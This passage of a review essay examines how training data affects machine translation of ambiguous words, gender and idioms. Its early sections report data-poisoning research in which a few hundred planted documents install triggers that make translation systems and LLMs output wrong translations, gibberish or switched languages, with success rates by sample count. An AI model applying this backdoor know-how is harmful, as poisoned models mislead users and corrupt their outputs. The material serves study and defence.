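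- **Giving trusted parallel data more weight** partly protected the systems in the 2021 study by Wang and colleagues, but cost more than 2 BLEU points.
- **Automatic filters** did little. In the multilingual study, two common filters kept most of the planted pairs, except for one kind that put sentences in the wrong language into the corpus.

### What the poisoning results add

These experiments confirm that a word's frequency in the clean data affects how often an attack succeeds. With 1,024 planted sentences and the simpler method, Wang and colleagues' attack on "Van Gogh", which occurred 14 times in the clean data, succeeded in 92 per cent of test sentences. The attack that called the earth "flat" succeeded in under 3 per cent. "Earth" occurred 342 times and "flat" was also common, so the network had many examples of their normal use. Xu and colleagues varied the numbers more systematically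 and found that when correct and planted examples were equally numerous, the attack succeeded more often as both numbers grew. The ratio alone therefore does not determine the outcome.

Xu and colleagues' poisoned system translated *helfen* ("to help") as "stop" in a sentence about refugees but as "help" in a sentence about immigrants. The frequency of *helfen* in training cannot explain this difference, because the same network produced both translations. The difference must come from the words that accompanied *helfen* in training. This is much clearer evidence for the effect of context than the BLEU differences in Fadaee's experiments.

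The planted pairs, however, taught a wrong translation, whereas Fadaee's additions mostly taught correct ones in new contexts. The attacks show that a few consistent pairings can tie a translation to a particular combination of words, but not how many varied contexts a network needs before it translates a word correctly in unfamiliar ones. Measuring that would require training sets in which a word occurs equally often but in more or fewer kinds of sentence, and a test that scores only that word's translation.

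### Evidence from large language models

Large language models learn from far more text, but a few hundred planted documents can still change what they write. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents in which a trigger string came before gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

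In a second experiment, closer to translation, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Again, the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text weakened the effect only slowly, but in Xu and colleagues' translation systems a second round of training almost removed it. That second round included correct examples of the targeted phrase, whereas clean text without the trigger gives a model no direct evidence against what it has learned about the trigger.

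The same distinction may explain why the large translation system needed thousands of planted pairs and the small one only 16. The large corpus contained thousands of correct translations of "immigrants", while the small one had no correct examples of the targeted phrase. If the findings of Souly and colleagues carry over to translation, these competing examples probably mattered more than the size of the corpus. It would then be hard to influence how an LLM translates a common word in a widely used language. But its translation of a new name, a technical term or a word in a language with little text online could still depend on a few documents, however large the training data.

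Whether such effects spread between languages in these models is less certain. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o in which poisoning one or two languages affected more than ten others, usually with a success rate above 90 per cent. In its own tests on other models, poisoning in English or Chinese had little effect on other languages. Researchers can study the question further with the English–French models described in *Gaperon* (2025), whose developers planted harmless triggers, each made of three Latin words, that switch the output from English to French or German.

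## How familiar word pairings lead to the wrong sense

The attackers in the poisoning experiments planted word pairings deliberately, but ordinary text also contains strong pairings, such as "hot spring" with *Quelle*. Emelin and colleagues tested whether counts of these pairings in the training data predict which sentences a model will mistranslate. They used two English–German corpora, one with 15 million pairs of film subtitles averaging about seven words per sentence, and one with 4.9 million pairs of parliamentary, news and web text averaging about 20. On each corpus they trained a Transformer, a recurrent network and a convolutional network, an older design in which each layer combines a word with its near neighbours. The six models each had 60 to 67 million parameters.

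### Measuring the pull of a context word

Emelin and colleagues chose about 100 English homographs, all nouns, whose senses have different German translations. They grouped the translations by sense using BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and then corrected the groups by hand. For "spring", the group for the season includes *Frühling* and *Lenz*, and the group for the water source includes *Quelle* and *Brunnen*. In each training pair, an alignment program found the German word for the homograph, and that word's group identified the sense.

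An attractor is a context word that occurred in training with one sense of a homograph and so biases the translation toward that sense. Emelin and colleagues counted every word that shared a sentence with the homograph as an attractor, so one word can be an attractor for several senses. In the subtitles, the most frequent attractors of "spring" were "summer", "winter" and "come" for the season, and "hot", "water" and "find" for the water source. For the coil, they were "like", "back" and "thing", which have no obvious connection with coils.

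The strength of an attractor's association with a sense is its disambiguation bias, for which Emelin and colleagues used two measures. The simpler one, FREQ, is the number of times the word $w$ occurred with the sense $s$. The other, positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), compares that number with what chance would produce. If the word and the sense had nothing to do with each other, the probability of finding them together would equal the product of their separate probabilities. PPMI is the logarithm of the ratio between the two, with negative values raised to zero:

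$$\mathrm{PPMI}(w,s)=\max\!\left(\log_2\frac{P(w,s)}{P(w)\,P(s)},\;0\right)$$

The paper prints this formula without the logarithm, almost certainly by mistake. A ratio of probabilities is never negative, so taking the larger of the ratio and zero would have no effect. Leaving out the logarithm would keep attractors with positive scores in the same order, but it would change the averages over sentences. The paper does not show which version the researchers computed.

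The bias of a whole sentence $X$ toward a sense is the average over its $|X|$ words. A word that never accompanied the sense in training contributes zero:

$$DB(X,s)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i=1}^{|X|}DB(w_i,s)$$

The difference score is the sentence's bias toward the strongest wrong sense minus its bias toward the right one. A positive score means the training counts favour a wrong translation.

One context word can change which sense of "spring" scores higher, as an example with invented counts shows. Suppose a corpus has 5,000 sentences with "spring", 4,000 about the season and 1,000 about water sources. The context words of "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988" occur in those sentences as follows, and all other words count as zero for simplicity.

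| Context word (invented counts) | With *Frühling* | With *Quelle* |
|---|---:|---:|
| met | 40 | 5 |
| wife | 20 | 5 |
| 1988 | 50 | 0 |
| hot | 30 | 600 |

Without "hot", the sentence has nine words. Its bias is 110/9, or 12.2, toward the season and 10/9, or 1.1, toward the water source. The difference score is −11.1, which favours the correct *Frühling*. With "hot", the averages over ten words are 14 and 61, and the score rises to +47. The year still favours the season, but the count for "hot" is much larger than all the others combined.

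"Hot" occurs in 630 of the 5,000 sentences. It appears with the water source about 4.8 times as often as expected by chance, which gives a PPMI of 2.25. It appears with the season much less often than expected, so that PPMI is zero. The two measures also differ for neutral words. If "day" occurred in a tenth of the sentences for each sense, its count would be higher for the season (400 versus 100) only because that sense is more common. Its PPMI would be zero for both.

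### How well the counts predict errors

Emelin and colleagues computed these scores for sentences held out of training. They recorded an error when the German word aligned with the homograph expressed a different sense from the reference translation.

Across the six models, the difference score based on counts had a rank-biserial correlation of 0.69 to 0.73 with errors. This measure compares every mistranslated sentence with every correctly translated one, and equals the share of pairs in which the mistranslated sentence has the higher score minus the share in which it has the lower one. A value of 0.7 therefore means that the mistranslated sentence had the higher score in about 85 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The difference score based on PPMI had a slightly weaker correlation, at 0.63 to 0.71, and sentence length did not predict errors.

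When both parts of the score were computed from counts, a low bias toward the right sense predicted errors better (correlations of −0.47 to −0.66) than a high bias toward a wrong one (0.33 to 0.42). Errors like the "hot spring" case, in which one strong attractor overrides good evidence, may therefore be less typical than errors in sentences with few familiar clues to the right sense.

The researchers then compared the 3,000 sentences with the highest difference scores in each domain with 3,000 random ones. The models made up to 6.1 times as many errors on the high-scoring sentences. The Transformer, the best of the three designs, correctly translated 77 to 82 per cent of the homographs in the high-scoring sentences, while accuracy on random sentences reached 96 per cent.

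Some of the apparent errors were probably faults in the test. Two bilingual judges labelled 1,000 unedited sentences from these sets, and their choices disagreed with the reference sense in 11.45 per cent of cases. Such faults are likely to be more common among sentences selected by bias. For example, if a translator or the alignment program has wrongly labelled a sentence about bathing as being about the season, its difference score will be very high. The real gap between the two sets is therefore probably smaller than reported.

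### Adding one adjective

A correlation does not show whether the context words cause the errors. To test this, Emelin and colleagues added an attractor of a wrong sense to sentences with homographs. Each attractor was a single adjective, either inserted or swapped for an existing one. They counted an edit as successful only if the model had translated the homograph correctly before the edit and translated it in the attractor's sense afterward.

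To keep the edited sentences natural and their meaning clear, they used an adjective with a homograph only if it had described that homograph in its correct sense in the training data. This allows "huge" before a baseball "bat" but rules out "flying". They discarded sentences whose context seemed too weak to settle the sense, which they checked by hiding the homograph's translation in the German reference and having a German language model predict it. They also rejected edits that made a sentence much less predictable to the English language model GPT-2. This left about 500,000 edited subtitles and 3.9 million edited sentences from the other corpus.

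In one subtitle, musicians play their songs until they have "worked out all the bugs". The Transformer correctly translated "bugs" as *Fehler* (errors), but when the researchers inserted "nasty" before it, the translation became *bösen Käfer* (evil beetles). In a sentence about the boot of a car, inserting "large" before "boot" changed the translation from *Kofferraum* (luggage compartment) to *Stiefel* (footwear). Neither adjective changes the sense of the English noun, so the German noun should have stayed the same.

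For the main test, the researchers selected the 10,000 edits in each domain whose adjectives had the highest difference scores. Between 4.62 and 24.39 per cent of these edits made the model choose the wrong sense, depending on the model and the domain, and the subtitle models were more vulnerable. Choosing edits by bias produced up to 4.25 times as many successful ones as choosing at random. Even with the most promising edits, the models kept the right sense in at least three-quarters of cases, so they evidently used other clues as well.

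The edits don't seem to have confused people much. The two judges disagreed with the intended sense in 11.23 per cent of the edited sentences, almost the same rate as for the unedited ones. They rated the edited sentences slightly less natural (3.94 against 4.18 on average, on a five-point scale), though their ratings agreed poorly with each other. According to a grammar checker, the edit introduced an error in 1 to 2 per cent of cases. Some edits also produced the wrong meaning. For example, "vampire" sometimes ended up in front of a baseball "bat" because faulty reference translations had made that combination look acceptable.

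### Sense frequency, context and chance

A model might make these errors with little attention to context, by choosing the most common sense whenever it is uncertain. To check this, Emelin and colleagues collected the 3,000 sentences in each domain with the rarest senses. These sentences made up 73 per cent of the high-bias set for subtitles and 64 per cent for the other corpus, so frequency accounts for much of what the difference score predicts. This is to be expected of the count-based version, where every neutral word raises the score of the more common sense, as "day" did in the invented example.

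The difference score based on PPMI, which corrects for how common each sense is, predicted errors nearly as well. This suggests that particular word pairings matter too. But the correction is incomplete because a rare sense occurs with fewer different words in training, so more of the words in a new sentence will add nothing to that sense's score.

The edited sentences provide better evidence because only an adjective changes, while the homograph and its correct sense stay the same. Sense frequency could still play a part if any change to a sentence makes a model choose the more common sense. But that alone would not explain why an edit's success also correlated with the adjective's PPMI difference, at 0.17 to 0.31. The correlation with the count difference, which also reflects sense frequency, was 0.26 to 0.44. Both frequency and context therefore seem to contribute.

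Neither the training data nor the model architecture fully determines which edits succeed. Emelin and colleagues measured the overlap between two models' successful edits by dividing the number that worked on both by the number that worked on at least one. Between different architectures trained on the same data, the overlap was 10 to 18 per cent for subtitles and 6 to 9 per cent for the other corpus. Between two Transformers trained on the same data with the same settings but different random starting values for their parameters, it was still only 25 per cent for subtitles and 12 per cent for the other corpus. If the same number of edits worked on each subtitle Transformer, a 25 per cent overlap would mean that about 40 per cent of the edits that worked on one also worked on the other.

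That overlap is higher than chance would produce. If one edit in twenty worked on each model and the two models failed independently, the overlap would be under 3 per cent. The training data thus make certain edits risky for any model, while the architecture and the random starting parameters affect which ones succeed. For many homographs, the competing senses presumably score almost equally, so small differences between trained parameters can change the translation.

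### Benchmarks for ambiguous words

The attractor method requires the training corpus, which developers of commercial systems do not release. To test such systems, researchers use fixed collections of sentences with ambiguous words. ContraWSD, the German test set by Rios and colleagues, originally measured whether a model assigned a higher probability to the reference translation than to a copy containing the wrong sense. Martelli, Perrella and colleagues (2024) object in *DIBIMT* that a system might never produce either sentence, or might reject the copy because it reads badly. ContraWSD also became too easy within a few years. MuCoW (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2019) covers 16 translation directions with more than 200,000 sentence pairs, but a program assembled it without human checking, so many of its examples are faulty.

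DiBiMT addresses these problems with manual work. A group at Sapienza University of Rome published it in 2022, and Martelli and colleagues extended it to eight target languages. It has 667 English sentences, each with one ambiguous word and hand-checked lists of its good and bad translations. For "He poured a shot of whiskey", the good German translations include *Gläschen* (a small glass) and the bad ones *Injektion*. A system's accuracy is the number of its translations with a good word divided by the number with either a good or a bad one. The table shows average accuracy across the languages for some of the 22 systems tested. The GPT-4 translations date from November 2023.

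| System | Accuracy on DiBiMT |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4 | 71.1% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 69.8% |
| DeepL | 65.7% |
| NLLB-200 (3.3 billion parameters) | 57.8% |
| Google Translate | 56.9% |
| OPUS, one model per language pair | 36.0% |

Every system translated rare senses less accurately than common ones. Martelli and colleagues ranked each word's senses by how often they occur in a hand-labelled English corpus. Average accuracy was 34.5 points lower for the rarest group of senses than for the most frequent sense, and the drop was almost as large for the best systems as for the worst. Over three-quarters of wrong-sense translations used a more common sense than the correct one. For instance, many systems translated "call" in "The ship will call in Honolulu tomorrow" as naming or telephoning.

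These accuracies don't measure the share of all ambiguous words that a system translates correctly. The test sentences are mostly usage examples from dictionaries, which contain many rare senses. The score also leaves out translations that match neither list, which were a quarter of GPT-4's output and 38 per cent on average. Average accuracy rose by about 20 points when annotators expanded the lists with words they had found in the output of some of the systems. The ranking of senses comes from general English, not from each system's training data, so DiBiMT can show a preference for common senses but can't trace it to particular word pairings.

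### Gender stereotypes

Translation into a language with grammatical gender involves a similar choice. English "doctor" can become *médico* or *médica* in Spanish, and the rest of the sentence doesn't always show which is right. WinoMT, a test set that Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer published in 2019, uses sentences that do, such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure". Systems often chose the masculine form anyway. The likely cause is the same as for "spring". If the masculine form of a profession dominates the training data, the pronoun has to outweigh many familiar pairings, as "1988" has to outweigh "hot".

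When a sentence leaves a person's gender open, there is no single correct choice, so the model's choice directly reflects its bias. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) compares these sentences with ones that make the gender clear, in translation from English into Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian. An unbiased model would be almost certain of the gender when the sentence makes it clear, and would otherwise divide the probability evenly between the forms. Current models, including some that developers had trained to be less biased, were not certain enough when the gender was clear and too certain when it was open.

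In *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) tested the opposite direction, from six languages without gendered pronouns into English. In contexts of leadership and professional success, GPT-4 and Google Translate chose male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones. Other sentences contained a clue to the right pronoun. For example, one in Indonesian says that Isabella likes sport and Ali likes music, then uses the neutral pronoun *dia* for the one who wants to become a professional athlete. GPT-4 chose the right pronoun in 89 per cent of such cases and Google Translate in 55 per cent. GPT-4's score may be inflated, because GPT-4 had written most of the English sentences the researchers used to build the test.

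GPT-4's accuracy on the whole test was only 36 per cent, but this reflects an unusual standard. When the gender was open, Zahraei and Emami accepted only the pronoun "one", as in "One is helpful and kind", which few human translators would write. The preference for male pronouns is much better evidence of bias than the overall score.

### Training with sense labels

One possible remedy is to provide information about word senses during training. *Reducing Disambiguation Biases in NMT by Leveraging Explicit Word Sense Information* (Campolungo, Pasini et al., 2022) opens with the sentence "The energy comes from a distant plant". In January 2022, Google Translate and DeepL both translated "plant" into Italian as *pianta*, the organism, although "energy" suggests a power station (*impianto*).

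Campolungo and colleagues labelled the nouns in a parallel corpus automatically. A program for word sense disambiguation (choosing a word's sense from a dictionary's list) scored the senses of each noun. The researchers then kept only senses that the noun shared with its translation. For example, "plant" and *impianto* each have several senses but share only the industrial one.

Next they continued the training of a finished Transformer, giving it each source sentence in two versions. The plain version $x'$ was the ordinary text, and in the tagged version $x''$ a vector representing the right sense followed each labelled noun. The loss for a translation $y$ was:

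$$\mathcal{L}=-\log P(y\mid x')-\log P(y\mid x'')+D_{KL}\big(P(y\mid x')\,\|\,P(y\mid x'')\big)$$

The first two terms are the usual loss for each version. The third, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model makes the same predictions for both versions and grows as the predictions diverge. Training therefore pushes the model to translate the plain sentence as it would with the labels, which the finished system doesn't need.

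On high-bias sentences selected by Emelin and colleagues' procedure, the error rate fell from 12.27 to 11.23 per cent, and on sentences with an inserted adjective it fell from 4.48 to 4.21 per cent. The method thus removed less than a tenth of the errors it was meant to prevent. BLEU rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points in translation from English into German, French and Spanish. The benefit did not carry over reliably to a different test, DiBiMT, where accuracy rose by one point in German and fell by 0.6 points in Spanish.

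The improvement seems to have come from the content of the labels, because the error rate on high-bias sentences rose to 12.56 per cent in a control experiment with random senses as labels. The quality of the labels may have limited the gain. The disambiguation program made more errors (13.7 per cent) than the translation model it was supposed to help (11.9 per cent) on the sentences where the two could be compared. Labels that the researchers had not checked against the translation made the model worse, so most of the useful information seems to have come from the parallel corpus.

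### Where large language models stand

*Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Iyer, Chen and Birch, 2023) was an early test of whether language models translate ambiguous words better than dedicated translation systems. In "The horse had a blaze between its eyes", DeepL translated "blaze" into Chinese as a flame, while the language model BLOOMZ correctly translated it as a white line. On the DiBiMT benchmark, BLOOMZ with 176 billion parameters scored 68.6 per cent in Spanish, against 63.9 for DeepL. It also led in Chinese, but DeepL remained well ahead in German, which the developers of BLOOMZ had not deliberately included in its training data.

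Iyer and colleagues found two ways to improve the models. One was to add example translations to the prompt that used the ambiguous word in the same sense. Five such examples raised BLOOMZ from 68.6 to 71.3 per cent in Spanish. The other was further training on up to 100,000 sentence pairs rich in rare senses and highly ambiguous words. This raised Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 49.8 to 63.3 per cent in Spanish and from 45.2 to 59.8 in Italian. These gains are far larger than the one from sense labels, though Alpaca also had more room to improve at translation in general, and its overall translation quality rose too.

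Language models in 2026 are very good at recognising which sense of an English word is meant. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) asked 57 models to choose the sense of words in a standard benchmark's sentences from a dictionary's list. The best model was correct in 95.6 per cent of cases, after three lexicographers had reviewed suspicious entries in the benchmark's answer key. GPT-4o had reached about 83 per cent on an earlier version of the benchmark, but corrections to the key account for part of the difference. The lexicographers often disagreed with one another on the hardest items, so many of the remaining errors concern distinctions that experts can't draw reliably either.

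Open models also do well when the senses are clearly distinct. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) tested a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on 20 ambiguous words with broad senses, and the model chose the correct sense in up to 97 per cent of cases. When asked whether a word had the same sense in two sentences, the model was right 95 per cent of the time if the prompt listed the possible senses and 86 per cent if it did not. Many of the errors came from distinctions that were too fine, such as treating a social club and a club's governing body as different senses.

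When translating, a model gets no list of senses to choose from. It has to detect the ambiguity, resolve it and find a suitable word in another language, so these scores probably overstate how reliably the same models translate ambiguous words. The scores still make it unlikely that the best models of 2026 would often mistake "spring" the season for a water source. But none of these studies tested such models with Emelin and colleagues' edits, and GPT-4's result on DiBiMT is three years old.

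Smaller models still make such errors. *DMDTEval* (Man, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines words whose translation depends on the field. In a legal text, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters translated "system" with the Chinese word for a technical system instead of the one for a legal framework. It chose the right word once the prompt named the field. Across five fields, adding the field name to a simple prompt raised average BLEU from 32.4 to 33.0. When the prompt already contained example translations, adding the field name lowered the score slightly.

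In multilingual models, a familiar pairing from one language can also influence the meaning a model gives a word in another. Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026), in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, asked 16 models to list five meanings of words in nine languages. For French *cravate*, which means a necktie, one model described trees tied together with *cravates*, as if the word had all the meanings of English "tie". Between 20 and 41 per cent of the listed meanings were invalid, depending on the model. The rate is high partly because many words have fewer than five meanings, so the models had to invent some. But about 70 per cent of the invalid meanings were valid for the corresponding English word.

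A preference for the common reading is harder to detect when a sentence has two legitimate readings, because either translation is acceptable. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models translated each ambiguous Chinese sentence 50 times. The models tended to settle on a frequent or fixed reading instead of producing both. Models with only basic pretraining varied their translations more than versions further trained to follow instructions. This further training seems to strengthen the preference for one reading, even when nothing in the sentence favors it.

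## Why idioms are mistranslated

The strong pairing in "hot spring" leads a model to the wrong sense of a single word. An idiom such as German *eine weiße Weste haben* (literally "to have a white vest", meaning to have a clean record) is harder because none of its words has the needed meaning on its own. *Weiß* and *Weste* mostly appear in the training corpus in their ordinary senses, so translating them as "white" and "vest" gives a low training loss in nearly every sentence. Nothing in the input marks the idiom as a unit, so the model can learn that it is one only from the few sentences in which a translator conveyed the idiomatic meaning.

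In *Examining the Tip of the Iceberg*, Fadaee, Bisazza and Monz (2018) tested a German news sentence saying that Coca-Cola and Nestlé did not exactly have *eine weiße Weste* (literally "a white vest", meaning a clean record). Google Translate produced "Both do not have just a white vest", and DeepL produced "Neither of them is exactly the same". In her thesis, Fadaee compares idioms to rare words because a phrase may be fairly common while its idiomatic meaning is often uncommon in the training data. Idioms can also be ambiguous because the same words can be used literally, as with "spill the beans".

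### A test set for idioms

The WMT test sets from 2008 to 2016 contained very few idioms, so Fadaee and colleagues built their own test set from training data. They took a list of idiomatic and colloquial phrases from dict.cc, an online dictionary, and searched for them in about 4.5 million German–English sentence pairs. The search allowed for different inflections and word orders and a few intervening words, because German often separates the parts of an idiom. They set aside 1,500 pairs containing 103 German idioms for testing and left 1,848 in the training data, with at least one example of each idiom. The training data therefore contained about 18 examples of each German idiom on average, and these sentences made up 0.04 per cent of it. They built a test set in the same way for 132 English idioms.

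BLEU measures the whole sentence, so the researchers added two scores for the idiom alone. Unigram precision is the share of words in the system's translation of the idiom that also occur in the human translation or the dictionary's. Word-level accuracy takes the number of correctly translated words $H$, subtracts the number of superfluous words $I$, and divides by the number of words $N$ in the correct translation:

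$$\mathrm{WAcc}=\frac{H-I}{N}$$

Fadaee and her colleagues trained a recurrent network to translate from German into English and compared it with an older phrase-based system, which stores translations of short word sequences. They also trained a version with a marker at the start of every source sentence that contained an idiom. Fadaee's thesis adds a version with the marker in the target sentence.

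| System | BLEU, standard tests | BLEU, idiom test | Unigram precision | Word-level accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phrase-based | 20.2 | 19.7 | 57.7 | 71.6 |
| Neural | 26.9 | 24.8 | 53.2 | 67.8 |
| Neural, marker in source | 25.2 | 22.5 | 64.1 | 73.2 |
| Neural, marker in target | 17.8 | 16.2 | 54.3 | 64.0 |

The neural system scored 2.1 BLEU points lower on the idiom test than on the standard tests, and the phrase-based system scored 0.5 points lower. These gaps are hard to interpret because the test sets differ in other ways. Comparing the two systems on the idiom test alone is more informative. The neural system translated whole sentences better than the phrase-based one but translated the idioms worse. A phrase-based system can store *alter Hase* (literally "old hare") and its translation "old hand" as a single entry. In one test sentence, the phrase-based system produced "an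 old hand", while the neural system produced "an old hase".

The marker in the source raised unigram precision by 10.9 points. It shows only that the sentence contains an idiom, not what the idiom means, so the training sentences must have contained enough information to translate many idioms better. The unmarked network lacked, among other things, a signal for when to use that information. But the marker lowered BLEU on both tests, and someone has to identify the idioms before translation begins. When the marker was in the target, the network had no such signal while translating, and its scores were much worse.

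The word-level accuracy of 67.8 counts individual words, including ones like "the" and "in", so it does not mean that the network translated two-thirds of the idioms correctly. The test set also includes phrases such as *vor Ort* ("on site"), which are hardly idiomatic, and some literal uses that the search could not exclude.

Fadaee also examined the decoder's attention in two sentences. She expected the decoder to attend to the whole idiom while translating each of its words, but it mostly attended to one word after another. This is weak evidence, because she examined only two sentences and the encoder may already have mixed the idiom's words into one another's vectors.

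### How often a phrase must appear

*Crossing the Threshold* (Liu, Chaudhary and Neubig, 2023) tests how many examples a network needs to learn an idiom, using an invented language that has only one. Its sentences consist of up to six numbers between 0 and 9, and the translation adds ten to each, so 3 becomes 13. The idiom is 0 followed by 1, which becomes 12 instead of 10 and 11. The researchers varied the size of the corpus and the number of sentences containing the idiom.

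The smallest of the three Transformers tested translated no exceptions correctly until about 10 per cent of the training sentences contained one, when it abruptly began translating all of them correctly. Fewer examples were enough if a special symbol always preceded the exception. Larger models and larger corpora made the results worse.

Networks learn some real idioms, even though none occurs in 10 per cent of sentences. The poisoning attacks also succeeded with far smaller shares of the data. The 10 per cent threshold is probably so high because the invented language is otherwise perfectly regular, which makes the network unusually likely to translate each number separately. But the finding that a clear clue helps is consistent with the effect of Fadaee's marker.

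Frequency matters in real languages too. Liu and colleagues tested DeepL and Google Translate on French, Finnish and Japanese idioms in late 2022, and both systems generally did better on idioms that were more common in film subtitles. DeepL translated *Vous devez avoir la dalle* ("You must be starving") as "You must have the slab". The researchers then improved their own translation model by giving sentences with possible idioms more weight in the training loss and letting the model look up similar training examples while translating. Accuracy on idiomatic sentences rose by an average of 10.4 percentage points, and it did not fall on sentences that used the same phrases literally.

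### How Transformers process idioms

*Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (Dankers, Lucas and Titov, 2022) studied Transformers that translate from English into seven European languages, using about 37,000 sentences with 1,482 idioms, each use labelled as figurative or literal. A program classified a translation as word for word if it contained a literal translation of one of the idiom's key words, usually a noun, and otherwise as a paraphrase. The models translated 76 to 82 per cent of the figurative uses word for word, depending on the language, compared with 91 to 95 per cent of the literal uses.

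These figures are not error rates, because a word-for-word translation can be correct when both languages share the idiom (Germans can also be "in the same boat"), and a paraphrase can be wrong. Human annotators confirmed 75 to 88 per cent of the paraphrase labels for figurative idioms. Still, the models clearly tended to translate idioms word for word.

Dankers and colleagues then compared figurative idioms that the models had paraphrased with literal uses that they had translated word for word. In the encoder, the words of the figurative idioms put more attention weight on one another and less on the rest of the sentence. The decoder put less weight on the idiom's noun and more on the source's end-of-sentence marker, which contains little information. Attention shifted similarly when poisoned systems reproduced a planted phrase about Albert Einstein. Once the encoder has grouped the words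 of an idiom, the decoder seems to produce a memorized paraphrase and rely less on the source.

The encoder draws less on neighbouring words for idioms than for ambiguous nouns. This is surprising because context determines whether a phrase like "at sea" is literal, as when it describes a sailor, or figurative, as when it describes a confused student. But a probe could distinguish figurative from literal uses better than a random baseline even from the embeddings, which contain no context, so for some idioms the phrase itself is apparently a sufficient clue.

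Attention weights alone don't show that one word influences another, so the researchers also intervened in the models. They first hid a chosen noun by preventing other tokens from attending to it. Hiding a noun inside the idiom changed the vectors of the idiom's other words more when the idiom was figurative than when it was literal. Hiding a noun elsewhere in the sentence changed those vectors less when the idiom was figurative. Both results agree with the attention weights.

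They also tried to remove the information that leads to a paraphrase. They trained a linear classifier to predict from an idiom's vectors whether the model would paraphrase it, deleted the component of the vectors that the classifier used, and repeated this with 50 classifiers. After the deletions, 27 per cent (Swedish) to 40 per cent (Spanish) of the previously paraphrased idioms were translated word for word. For instance, the Dutch translation of "we don't see eye to eye" changed from a phrase meaning "we don't agree" to the literal *we zien geen oog tegen oog*.

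In a control experiment, Dankers and colleagues repeated the procedure but deleted information about how common the idiom's words were. This turned 27 to 34 per cent of the paraphrases into word-for-word translations, and for German and Swedish it was as effective as the original procedure. The results therefore don't isolate a feature that marks a phrase as an idiom, but they do suggest that these models revert to word-for-word translation when their vectors lose information. Because of this, Dankers and colleagues warn that training methods which encourage models to build meanings from parts, a goal in the debate on compositionality, could make idiom translation worse.

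### Idioms in large language models

Language models are trained on far more idioms and translate them better, but they still translate some too literally, especially in languages with less training data. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, R'baiti et al. (2026) checked 100 of GPT-4.1's English translations of figurative language in Moroccan Arabic. They labelled 43 as too literal and found other changes of meaning in 7.

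*G-IdiomAlign* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asked models to pick the equivalent of an idiom in another language from four options, one of which was a literal translation. Literal translations were a dominant source of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 65 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 54 per cent, or 63 per cent when it reasoned before answering. Some of the errors probably reflect flaws in the test, because a program matched the idioms and, for most language pairs, AI judges considered only about 69 per cent of sampled matches fully equivalent.

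Automatic quality scores can hide overly literal translations of idioms. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) pairs English sentences containing idioms with literal and idiomatic translations in nine languages. A 2022 metric from the COMET family gave the literal translations average scores 7 to 45 per cent higher than the idiomatic ones. Only two of eleven dedicated metrics and one of ten language models consistently preferred the idiomatic translations. All of these systems score a translation without a human reference.

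*Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (Liu, Ghosh and Jiang, 2025) used two such metrics to test eight systems, including Google Translate and three based on language models, and found lower quality in sentences with verbal idioms such as "spill the beans". One of the metrics belongs to a type that Marmonier and colleagues found to favour literal translations in most languages, so it may have understated the problem. Human raters also tended to score the best WMT systems from 2017 to 2024 lower on sentences with such expressions, while human translators were less affected.

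### Misleading explanations

An LLM translator can receive an explanation of an idiom in its prompt, for example from an automatic dictionary search. *Exposing the Cracks* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when that explanation is wrong. The study used 200 sentences for each of ten translation directions between English and eight other languages, and a language model generated the faulty explanations.

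Their main measure, Fidelity, is GPT-4o-mini's rating of how well a translation conveys the idiom's meaning. A 3 means the translation conveys the meaning perfectly, a 1 means it misses the meaning, and a 0 means it contradicts it. In a test on three language pairs, Fidelity correlated with human ratings at 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.32 to 0.57 for COMET. The table gives average Fidelity for Qwen3-8B, which can translate with or without a reasoning phase. The examples explain the Finnish idiom *kankkulan kaivoon*.

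| Explanation | Example | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Correct | down the drain | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct, words reordered | drain the down | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Literal | to Kankkula's well | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Literal, one noun changed | to Kankkula's house | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Opposite | to good use | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Correct explanations helped a great deal, even when their words were scrambled, but explanations that gave the opposite meaning made the translations worse than no explanation. COMET scores barely reflected this harm. Without reasoning, the average score was 68.5 with no explanation and 68.2 with an opposite one. Opposite explanations also harmed translations by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. When it translated from Hindi, Japanese and French, its Fidelity was 1.6 to 2.4 without an explanation and 0.8 to 1.2 with an opposite one.

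A model can get a low Fidelity score because it followed the explanation or because it simply translated badly. The second measure, the Context Adoption Rate, is therefore the share of translations that contain something from the explanation that was missing when the model translated without it. For French idioms, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters had a rate of 67 per cent with correct explanations and 68 per cent with opposite ones, so it used most of the wrong explanations. The two rates are not fully comparable, because a model that already translates an idiom correctly has nothing to adopt from a correct explanation. Human checks suggest that the measure misses some adoptions, so the true rates may be higher.

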